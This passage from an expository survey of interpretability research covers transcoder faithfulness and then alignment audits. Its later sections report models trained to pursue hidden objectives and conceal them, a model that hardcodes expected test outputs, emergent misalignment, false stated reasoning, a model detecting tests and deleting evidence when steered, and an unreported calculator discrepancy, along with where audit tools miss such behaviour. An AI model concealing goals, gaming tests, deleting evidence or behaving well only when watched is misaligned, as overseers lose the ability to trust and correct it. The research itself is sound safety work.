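|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |

At each step, the two graphs lose about the same share to errors, but the per-layer graph has more steps. On another prompt, the average path from token to output had a length of 2.3 with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. As a rough check, raising the share kept at each step to the power of the path length gives 0.80^2.3 = 0.60 for the CLT and 0.78^3.7 = 0.40 for per-layer transcoders, close to the replacement scores in the table.

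Pruning lowers both scores, because the nodes it removes count as errors. In the acronym example, completeness was 0.87 with the lightest pruning, 0.70 at the usual threshold and 0.58 with the heaviest pruning. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score the published supernode diagrams, which leave out even more, including necessary but uninteresting parts such as latents that recognise a maths problem.

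Neither score measures faithfulness. If a transcoder reproduces an MLP's output perfectly but computes it differently from the MLP, the graph has no error nodes and both scores are 1.

### A transcoder that memorises

Olah shows how this can happen in a toy model that replaces each number in a list with its absolute value. Two ReLU units per number do this exactly:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Transcoders trained on random sparse lists found these units. Olah then made 5% of the training data a single repeated point, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). The transcoder learned an extra latent for it, which adds

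p · ReLU(λ (p · x) − b)

to the output. With λ = 1 and b = 2, for example, the latent has a value of 1 at p, so it writes the correct answer there, and it is off on nearly all other inputs. The ordinary latents for the first three numbers shifted so that they stayed off at p. One active latent then does the work of three, which lowers the sparsity penalty, much as in feature absorption. How much the transcoder memorised depended on the product of two things, the strength of the sparsity penalty and the frequency of the repeated point.

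The model has no special rule for p, so a graph that contains this latent includes a step the model never performs. The difference matters on unusual inputs such as 2p, where the correct output is 2 for each of the first three numbers, but the memorising latent writes 6 − 2 = 4.

Olah thinks an SAE with a latent for a frequent input would be less misleading than a transcoder with one, because an SAE describes only what the activations contain. Transcoders are meant to describe how the model computes, and he thinks researchers, himself included, underestimated how much changed when they moved from SAEs to transcoders in 2024.

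His possible repair uses the Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. In the real model, the first output at p depends only on the first input. In the transcoder that memorised p, it depends on all three. Olah added a penalty for the difference between the two Jacobians:

‖J_MLP v − J_transcoder v‖²

Here v is a random vector, and using it avoids computing the whole table. The penalty removed the memorising latent, but some other latents remained slightly distorted. Olah doubts that a transcoder for a real model should match the Jacobian perfectly, because superposition adds many small effects to the Jacobian that are not worth explaining. He presents the work as an informal note and asks readers to have little confidence in its claims.

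### Steps that disappear

An ordinary transcoder can misrepresent the model's mechanism only within one layer. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can also do so across layers, because a latent in an early layer can write directly to the output of a later MLP. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, an ICML 2026 paper, tested this on a toy model that computes a logical function in known steps. The CLT replaced the multi-step circuit with a sum of one-step circuits, which matched the model's behaviour but didn't show the intermediate steps that produced it.

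A small example shows why training can favour this. Take a model with four inputs, a, b, c and d, each 0 or 1. It has to output 1 if exactly one of a and b is 1 and exactly one of c and d is 1. Its first MLP computes

ReLU(a − b), ReLU(b − a), ReLU(c − d), ReLU(d − c)

and its second adds up these four results, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU. A faithful CLT would have four latents in the first layer and one in the second. Over the 16 possible inputs, an average of 1.25 latents would be active.

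A CLT with no latents in the second layer can still reconstruct both layers of this model perfectly. Its first layer has 12 latents, one for each input on which any of the model's units is active. Each latent writes the correct intermediate results to the first MLP's output and the correct answer to the second's. On average, only 0.75 latents are active. This CLT is a lookup table, and matching the output at every layer doesn't rule it out, so the safeguard in the sorting comparison fails here. A graph would show the answer coming straight from the inputs, although in the real model the second MLP needs the first's results to compute it.

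The penalty that Ameisen and colleagues use for CLTs also increases little when a latent writes to more layers. It depends on the combined length of the latent's decoder directions, which grows only with the square root of the number of layers if the directions are equally long. For example, if each activation, the length of each direction and the constant c in the penalty are all 1, the penalty is tanh √2, or 0.89, for one latent that writes to two layers, and 2 tanh 1, or 1.52, for two latents that write to one layer each.

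A language model has far too many possible inputs for any dictionary to hold a complete lookup table, so the toy model doesn't show how often this happens in practice. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* offers what it calls preliminary evidence from real language models, in which CLTs and per-layer transcoders sometimes imply sharply different circuits for the same behaviour. When they differ, at least one must be misleading, but it's hard to tell which without a known mechanism to compare with. Per-layer transcoders aren't a safe standard, since the transcoder that memorised p was a per-layer one.

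The short paths that make this failure possible are also the main benefit of a CLT. Ameisen and colleagues point out that if the dictionary lacks the latent for one link in a long chain, nobody can trace the path back past that link. They also give an example of what a CLT may hide. On the prompt about Zagreb and Copenhagen, latents for Copenhagen in the per-layer graph activate latents for Denmark, and the two then reinforce each other over several layers. The CLT graph contains none of this. They acknowledge that the CLT is unfaithful if the model really works this way.

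This kind of error removes steps but doesn't add them, so it casts more doubt on the shortcut from Dallas to Austin than on the route through Texas, which the interventions also support.

### Why the model attended to a token

Other failures don't depend on the transcoder's quality. The method holds attention patterns fixed, so a graph can show that information moved from one token to another but not why. Ameisen and colleagues say they found many prompts for which this makes the graph essentially useless.

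In one prompt, the writer remembers enjoying visits to Aunt Sally, and the next sentence breaks off after a second "Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The attribution graph has an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output, which shows that the model outputs the name because it appeared before, but not why the model attended to that word. Researchers had explained this years earlier in much simpler models, where certain attention heads attend to a token that followed an earlier copy of the current one.

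Another prompt is a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph traces the answer "B" to a latent for tokens that follow "(b)", but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, published a repair in July 2025. An attention head gives a score to each pair of tokens: the query, where the model is gathering information, and the key, where the information might come from. The score is a product of the two residual streams with a fixed matrix W between them. If SAEs describe each stream as a sum of latents, the score splits into one term for every pair of latents:

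score = Σ aᵢ bⱼ (uᵢᵀ W vⱼ) + terms for offsets and errors

Here aᵢ and uᵢ are the activation and direction of a latent at the query, and bⱼ and vⱼ are those of a latent at the key. If the activations are 2 and 3 and the part in brackets is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score.

The researchers also need to know which heads produced a given edge. Between latents many layers apart, information can pass through a chain of heads, and the number of possible chains grows exponentially with the distance. Kamath and colleagues avoid these chains by training SAEs on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers. But they no longer replace the MLPs with transcoders, so the effects that pass through MLPs are again nonlinear and may hold only for the prompt being studied.

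On the Aunt Sally prompt, the heads that copy "Sally" respond to names in general and to latents that mark "Sally" as the name of an aunt or uncle. Another set of heads added that mark earlier, when the model processed "Sally", by attending to the title before it. When the researchers suppressed the aunt-or-uncle latents in the scores of the relevant heads (3 to 10% of all heads), the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common aunt names instead.

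In the multiple-choice question, the heads attend to tokens with "correct answer" latents, and do so more strongly when the context calls for a choice among options. The researchers tested this by suppressing those latents on option B and adding them to A or C, and report that the results supported this mechanism. They could only partly explain how the model recognises the correct answer, because error nodes hid the inputs that came from other tokens.

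Kamath and colleagues also used the method to find a mechanism that nobody had proposed for these prompts. When the model is asked whether a banana is yellow, some heads attend from the colour to "banana" if the two match, which leads to "Yes", and others do so if they don't match, which leads to "No". Replacing yellow with red in the inputs to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The researchers found no clear sign that the model recalls the banana's colour and compares it with the one in the question, as one might expect. The same heads seem to check whether 18 + 5 = 23.

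The repair explains a token's score, but the attention that token gets also depends on the other tokens' scores. A token with a score of 3 gets 88% of a head's attention if the only other token scores 1, but half if the other also scores 3. To explain why a head attended to one token, a researcher may have to find out why the others scored lower, which so far means inspecting them by hand.

### Errors, silent latents and narrow latents

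Error nodes can completely hide the origin of a behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a program that steals passwords, disguising the request with scrambled spelling and irregular capitals. The model refused, but nearly all the graph's nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. They think the CLT reconstructs such text badly because it saw little like it in training. This seriously limits safety research, where people often study unusual inputs such as jailbreaks. Larger dictionaries reduce the error, but no one has a complete remedy.

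Graphs also leave out inactive latents, even when their inactivity explains the answer, as with the "can't answer" latents for Michael Jordan. Without a second prompt that activates such latents, researchers would have to search tens of millions of inactive ones. Ameisen and colleagues suggest suppressing the active latents one at a time and looking for inactive ones that become active. This would find latents that a single active latent inhibits, but could miss those that several inhibit together.

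A third problem is feature splitting, which left the twelve "during" prompts without a shared latent. Latents became less general as CLTs grew, but a smaller CLT would capture less of the computation. Supernodes make a single graph readable, but graphs remain hard to compare because a different subset of the relevant latents may be active on each prompt. Ameisen and colleagues expect the solution to need dictionaries with several levels of generality, and mention Matryoshka SAEs as one candidate.

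### Circuits of neurons

Many of these problems come from the substitute dictionary, and two groups have tried to do without it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, used the model's own neurons instead. They argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to neurons because they used the coordinates of the MLP's output, where a matrix has already mixed the neurons together. Unlike these mixed coordinates, each neuron has its own nonlinear function, which favors individual neurons as units of computation.

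They repeated the test of subject-verb agreement that Marks and colleagues had used, now on Llama 3.1 8B. They ranked the neurons by their estimated effect on the choice between "is" and "are" (or similar pairs), kept the top ones and set all the others to their average values. If m is the difference between the logits of the right and the wrong verb, the score for the circuit is

(m with only the circuit − m with nothing) / (m of the full model − m with nothing)

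A perfect circuit scores 1, and the model without that circuit scores 0. At the same quality, circuits of neurons were about one hundredth the size of circuits of output coordinates, but somewhat larger than circuits of SAE latents.

A better way of estimating effects closed the remaining gap. Like an attribution graph, this method freezes attention and normalisation at their values for the prompt, but it also freezes the nonlinear part of each neuron. It needs one backward pass through the model instead of the older method's ten. With it, circuits of about 200 neurons scored nearly perfectly on both tests. As in the test by Marks and colleagues, error nodes helped the SAE circuits, while a circuit of neurons doesn't need them.

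The researchers also repeated the Dallas example on the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. They found small groups of neurons that map a city to its state, and changing these neurons changed the answer.

A small circuit can still be hard to interpret. Ameisen and colleagues had also built graphs from neurons, ignoring weak activations, and found them clearly worse than both kinds of transcoder on every measure, including how well a language model could explain each unit. Arora and colleagues show that a few neurons are enough to control a behaviour, but this doesn't show that each neuron has one meaning. Because their estimates freeze attention, they also miss effects that come through changes in attention patterns, as attribution graphs do. The 200 neurons are only part of the mechanism for choosing the verb, because attention keeps working as usual in the test.

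### Models trained with sparse weights

The other approach changes the model instead of the tool. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code with most of their weights fixed at zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, November 2025). After every training step, the algorithm keeps only the largest weights in each matrix, about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few places, so the model has little room to spread a concept over many of them.

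The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations, and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each one. Circuits in the sparse models had about a sixteenth as many edges as those in ordinary models with the same overall prediction loss.

One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges and works in two steps:

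1. In the first MLP, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

Unlike an attribution graph, this circuit explains why the head attends where it does. In tests, the model still did the task when the researchers set everything outside the circuit to its average value, and did much worse when they removed only the circuit.

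Researchers used another circuit to predict a mistake they hadn't yet seen. To decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two, the model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far. More tokens make this average smaller, so the model should misjudge the nesting in long lists. It did, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Predicting failures on new inputs is a harder test than researchers have applied to most attribution graphs.

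Gao and colleagues studied three circuits closely, choosing ones that looked simple, and each took about a day of work. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models can be interpreted individually, which is not true of ordinary models.

The sizes of these circuits can't be ranked against those of Arora and colleagues. The 12 nodes include attention but come from a small model doing a very simple task, whereas the 200 neurons exclude attention but come from an ordinary, widely used model with 8 billion parameters.

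Gao and colleagues describe their sparse-weight models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and unlikely ever to match the best ordinary models. They have not scaled beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. To explain an existing model, they propose training a sparse one alongside it, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations at every layer. Their results with this method are preliminary. Each bridge is in effect an SAE whose latents are the sparse model's activations, so the sparse model becomes another replacement model, and researchers would again have to show that it works the same way as the original.

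## Audits and examinations before release

A partly wrong description of a model can still lead an investigator to a real problem. In an alignment audit, investigators look for unwanted behaviour without being told what it is. Researchers test which tools help by planting a problem in a model and seeing which investigators find it. AI companies have also begun to examine latents in their own models before release, when nobody knows in advance what problems the models have.

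### A planted objective

The best-known planted problem comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and others published in March 2025. The target exploits the biases of reward models, the models that score a language model's answers during training. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how the researchers made it from Claude 3.5 Haiku:

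1. They trained the model on synthetic documents about an invented study, supposedly from the University of Oxford. The study lists 52 preferences that all reward models are said to share. Some are harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and some are harmful, such as an aversion to telling people to see a doctor.
2. They then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences in its answers and to conceal that it was doing so.

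An auditor who notices chocolate in an omelette recipe has found only a symptom of the model's objective, which also explains the missing advice about doctors.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts how four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three of them found it. Skilled people can therefore uncover an objective that a model has been trained to hide. But with only four teams, it is hard to separate the effect of a tool from that of the people using it, and a team that has learned the objective can't repeat the exercise.

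In July 2025, Trenton Bricken and others replaced the human auditors with agents, which are language models that use tools and can be restarted from scratch as often as needed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that these agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the target model, but failed with one trained on data that lacked the invented documents. The SAE may therefore have worked mainly as an indirect way to search the training data.

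Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a similar test with a newer agent and an SAE trained only on generic text. The SAE did not reliably help in any combination of tools. In their reports, the agents cited latents for individual quirks, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the bias of reward models. This fits the coverage tests on Claude 3 Sonnet, in which rare concepts usually had no latent.

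Plain text search worked well when the agents could search only data from the first stage of training. They often searched for "reward model" and found the invented study almost immediately. They did worse when they could also search data from later stages, because they looked mainly in that later data.

### Fourteen behaviours in 56 models

A tool that works on one planted objective may fail on others. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B with 14 different behaviours. Some versions flatter every user, some have a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and others praise the work of Anthropic's researchers but treat everyone else normally. The researchers made four versions for each behaviour by planting it in one of two ways (with example conversations or with documents describing it) and then using one of two kinds of training to stop the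 model from confessing.

An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools helped it prompt the model under investigation. In one of them, a second language model wrote many varied text openings, the model under investigation continued them outside the chat format, and the agent read the results. This raised the success rate to 58.0%.

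For the SAE tool, the researchers ran 50 general questions through the target, listed the 50 most active latents at each token, and discarded tokens where the labels had no common theme. The tool gave little benefit on any type of model. Its best result was on a model that is sceptical of AI regulation. The agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE, where latents for AI governance and criticism of government led the agent to ask about specific laws. But this model was one of 12 that the researchers had used to develop their tools, and the best prompting tools found the same behaviour in 15 of 16 runs.

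In another case, the agent failed to use good evidence from the SAE. The target model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. One active latent represented the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent went on to ask general questions about puzzles and coding. A person might have understood the clue, so the benchmark measures the agent's skill as well as the tool's value.

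The results also depended on how the behaviours were planted. On models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, the five tools that use the model's internals succeeded in 46.9% of runs on average, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. With the stronger training, they did slightly worse than chat alone. Nobody knows which of these models most resembles one that has developed a hidden aim by accident. All 56 models have a planted behaviour, so the benchmark can't be used to measure how often an agent would accuse a normal model.

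### The toxic persona

OpenAI used an SAE to look for the cause of a problem researchers already knew about. Jan Betley and others had found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they named emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues got the same effect by fine-tuning it on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and personal finance. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly.

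To find out what had changed inside the model, they compared it before and after fine-tuning:

1. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on the middle layer of GPT-4o, using part of the model's original training data.
2. They ran the original and the fine-tuned model on 44 questions that might bring out misaligned answers. For each latent i, they computed Δᵢ = (average zᵢ after fine-tuning) − (average zᵢ before).
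3. They took the 1,000 latents with the largest increases and steered the original model with each.
4. They kept the ten that produced the most misaligned answers while at most 10% of the answers were incoherent.
5. They read the texts on which these ten were most active.

The strongest latent, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" latent, is active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and turning it down made the fine-tuned models less misaligned. Several of the other latents respond to sarcasm.

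These results suggest that the effect occurs because GPT-4o learned from its training text to imitate many kinds of character, including people who give bad advice. On this explanation, fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the bad advisers because they make such advice more likely, and the model also takes on the rest of their behavior. Separate support came from OpenAI's reasoning models, which sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning after training that rewarded bad answers.

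No single latent reproduced the behaviour of any fine-tuned model, so the explanation is incomplete. The toxic persona latent led to more illegal suggestions but not more factual errors, while one of the sarcasm latents caused factual errors.

### Detecting misalignment with one latent

The increase in the toxic persona latent's activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. This is partly because the researchers had chosen the latent from a ranking by average increase in activation across nine of the misaligned models. They report, though, that any one of these models would have been enough to find the most important latents.

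A better test is whether the latent becomes more active before the behaviour appears. Wang and colleagues trained models on good and bad examples mixed in different proportions. The latent's activation rose clearly when only 5% of the examples were bad, although the models still scored zero for misalignment. Misaligned answers appeared when 25% of the health advice examples were bad, or 75% of the code examples. The latent was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. That model scored zero on the same questions but was more deceptive in other tests.

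The researchers also repeated the comparison using only the fine-tuning data, without the 44 questions. The toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still among the 100 with the largest increases, so a person reading the labels might have noticed them without knowing what to look for. But the researchers needed the questions to confirm that these latents caused the misalignment.

Wang and colleagues call this a relatively straightforward audit. They already knew what the misbehaviour was, could produce it easily and had a model that could recognise it. The fine-tuning was also brief and narrow, so misalignment was likely to be among the largest changes. They say SAEs let them make progress faster than simpler methods did, but this is their impression, not a measured comparison. Their remedy, which did not use the latents, was to fine-tune a misaligned model on correct code for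 35 steps, with four examples per step. This brought its misalignment score down to 0.1%.

The comparison also picks up changes unrelated to misalignment. A model fine-tuned on medical advice will have more active medical latents, whether the advice is good or bad. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) adapts the method so that changes due to the subject cancel out. For each subject, it takes the 200 latents whose activation increased most as possible causes and the 200 whose activation decreased most as possible remedies. The researchers then choose among them by label, prioritising jailbreaks, toxic content, manipulation and mockery. This makes the list manageable, but it favours latents whose labels already suggest misalignment.

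Harmless changes can hide the important one. In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar trained a 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model to use hidden hints in multiple-choice questions while writing false reasons for its answers. The model was right 98% of the time with hints and 38% without, and it never mentioned the hints. They then applied a cross-layer transcoder trained on the original model, expecting it to reconstruct the new model badly wherever training had added something. The transcoder pointed to a few layers, but only about a tenth of the total change was connected with the hints, and the transcoder couldn't distinguish that part from harmless changes in format.

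### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the sense of being tested

A system card is the report that a company publishes about a model when releasing it. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, from September 2025, describes what the company believes to be the first examination of a leading model's internals before release. The examination focused on evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises that it is being tested and may behave well only for that reason.

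The investigators trained an SAE on the middle layer of a version of the model from partway through training. They compared an early version with the final one and ranked the latents by how much their activity had grown on tests of misbehaviour. Latents near the top of the ranking included ones for fake or suspicious content, fictional entities, machine-generated text, and discussions of AI safety. In one set of tests they measured activity only on the prompts, so the model's remarks about being tested could not have caused the increase. The top ten for that set also included latents for word fragments and JavaScript code, so a person still had to decide which ones mattered.

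Latents for harmful, mystical-sounding AI characters and for jailbreaks about misaligned AI became less active, which suggests that the model's behaviour had improved for reasons besides recognising tests.

To see whether the recognition affected behaviour, the investigators steered the model away from 14 directions. Ten came from latents. The other four came from pairs of sentences, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and the same sentence with "real", by subtracting the activations on one from those on the other. The main test had 100 invented situations in which the model could gain from doing something wrong:

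| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Says it may be a test | Acts wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | over 80% | 0% |
| Steered away from test-related directions | significantly less often | 0 to 9%, depending on the direction |
| Steered along ten random latents | somewhat less often | 0% |

The older Claude Sonnet 4, without any steering, acted wrongly in about 11% of these situations. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an assistant that had leaked company material and could delete the evidence unnoticed. Normally, it refused to delete the files and did not mention a test. When the investigators suppressed the direction representing being tested, it deleted them. The direction therefore seems to have influenced the model even when it did not mention being tested.

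The random latents are an important control because any strong disturbance might make a model behave badly. Their directions matched those of the other latents in length, but not the directions from the sentence pairs, so they are a proper control only for the latents. The investigators chose the steering strengths by trial and error. They can't rule out that some directions mix recognition of a test with ethical behaviour, although neither the sentence pairs nor the latents' labels mention ethics.

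The effect varied a lot between tests. Suppression raised the rate of wrong actions from zero to a few percent (one or a few cases out of 50) in a test about sabotaging research, but had no effect in one about financial crimes. An earlier version of the model was more sensitive to the same steering.

Anthropic also checked whether the latents matter without steering. The investigators sampled ten answers to each of the 100 prompts from the earlier version. Among answers that didn't mention a test, the activity of the four latents predicted misalignment weakly, but better than chance. Recognition of tests therefore explains a small part of the differences between answers. The search for changed latents found none for deception or secrecy, but Anthropic does not treat this as proof that there were none.

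A second method in the same examination needs no dictionary. It exaggerates the difference between two models when choosing each next token:

new logits = logits of the new model + α (logits of the new model − logits of the old one)

If a word has a logit of 2 in the new model and 1 in the old one, α = 1 raises it to 3. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the new model and Claude Sonnet 4 as the old one, remarks about being tested became more frequent and often appeared earlier. Unlike an SAE, the method shows differences only as text, but it requires no labeling.

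### Natural-language autoencoders

Anthropic continued to use latents and graphs in 2026. *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, describes an SAE trained on activations from about two-thirds of the way through the model. The examiners used gradients to find the latents that contributed to a given behaviour. The latents' labels include "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". In June 2026, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* presented early work on a new kind of SAE.

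By then the company had a tool that describes activations in English instead of listing latents. A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two adapted copies of the model under study. The first copy receives an activation in place of a word and generates a short description of it. The second, cut off at the layer the activation came from, reconstructs the activation from the description. Training reduces the squared error of the reconstruction, as it does for an SAE. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their NLAs capture 60 to 80% of the variance.

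Minimizing that error does not require the text to be readable, so the researchers first train both copies on summaries of ordinary text. They then use a penalty to keep the first copy's wording close to the style of those summaries.

The descriptions help researchers form hypotheses quickly. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer, and even before the word "vodka" in the prompt. This made the researchers suspect training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer, and they found such examples.

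In another case from the examination of Opus 4.6, researchers used an attribution graph, which takes more work than the NLA, to test a specific idea that the NLA had suggested. They gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. According to the NLA, the model had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that. The graph supported this explanation. A latent for numbers ending in 91 was already active on the problem, and it outweighed a latent for numbers ending in 92 on the calculator's output.

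In the same examination, the researchers again studied evaluation awareness. They sampled 50 tokens from each answer and counted the answer as showing awareness if any of the descriptions for those tokens referred to a test. On seven of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of answers showed awareness by this measure without stating it in their text, compared with 4% in ordinary programming sessions. Making the prompts more realistic tended to lower the share.

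*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out that a state representing how artificial a prompt looks would respond the same way, so these results don't show that the model believes it is being tested. The same objection applies to the latents for fake and fictional content in Claude Sonnet 4.5, although steering those latents did change the model's behaviour.

A description can restore an activation without being true. Suppose an NLA describes a state as active on "sorry" and "unfortunately" and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. Those two words may be enough to restore the activation, in which case training would not correct the claim about the model's decision if it were false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their NLAs often state false details about the prompt, and they trust themes that recur over several tokens more than single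 claims.

*How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders*, from summer 2026, tested a natural language autoencoder (NLA) whose training started from deliberately bad guesses, such as describing a baking recipe as a text about dogs. After training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as an NLA that had started from sensible guesses, but 99.3% of its statements were implausible. If larger models give the same result, an NLA's descriptions make sense mostly because of its first training examples, not because of the pressure to reconstruct activations.

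### The planted objective again

The NLA outperformed the SAE in the planted-objective test. Agents with the NLA sometimes found the objective without access to the training data. Typically, they got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then read an NLA description of this as a known bias of reward models. The NLA's training text did not contain the invented study, but the NLA began as a copy of the target model, which had already learned from the study.

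Two choices made this success easier. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the NLA at a layer where earlier work had located a latent for reward-model bias. NLAs trained at a later layer did not mention reward models, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to pick. The researchers also extended the grading rules to count evidence from inside the model, which they found the older rules undervalued. The SAE used the same layer and the same rules, so neither choice explains why it did worse.

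Activation oracles, a related tool, are language models trained to answer questions about an activation, such as which language the text is in. In AuditBench they beat ordinary chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours. However, the wording of a question can hint at the answer, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could shift their oracles' scores by ten percentage points.

### Problems that an audit would miss

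AuditBench tests audits on planted behaviours, so misses can be counted. The best tool failed in 42% of runs, even with ten guesses per run. The chance of success differs greatly between behaviours, so repeating an audit doesn't help much with those the tool is poorly suited to find. If every run had the same independent chance of success, two runs would find 82% of the behaviours (1 − 0.42²). Audits using chat alone found the model that protects animals in 60 of 64 runs but rarely found the one that favours Anthropic's researchers, and none of the tools that use model internals helped with that one.

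An examiner of a model that a company releases can count the problems found but not those that remain. Tests on a limited number of prompts can also miss rare failures. A model that acts wrongly in 3% of situations would still behave well in all 100 of a random sample about one time in 20. Results from models with planted behaviours may also be a poor guide to released models. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model, which could make their target models easier to audit than one whose faults emerged more diffusely. Barez and colleagues consider it unclear whether current mechanistic methods are sufficient for the failures that behavioural tests handle badly.

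Outside researchers can check only some of this work. They can rerun AuditBench because its models and agent are public. Anthropic has also released code and trained NLAs for open models, and other groups have reproduced emergent misalignment in open models with as few as half a billion parameters. But OpenAI and Anthropic found the latents in GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 by examining their own models, and repeating those examinations would require access to the models' activations.
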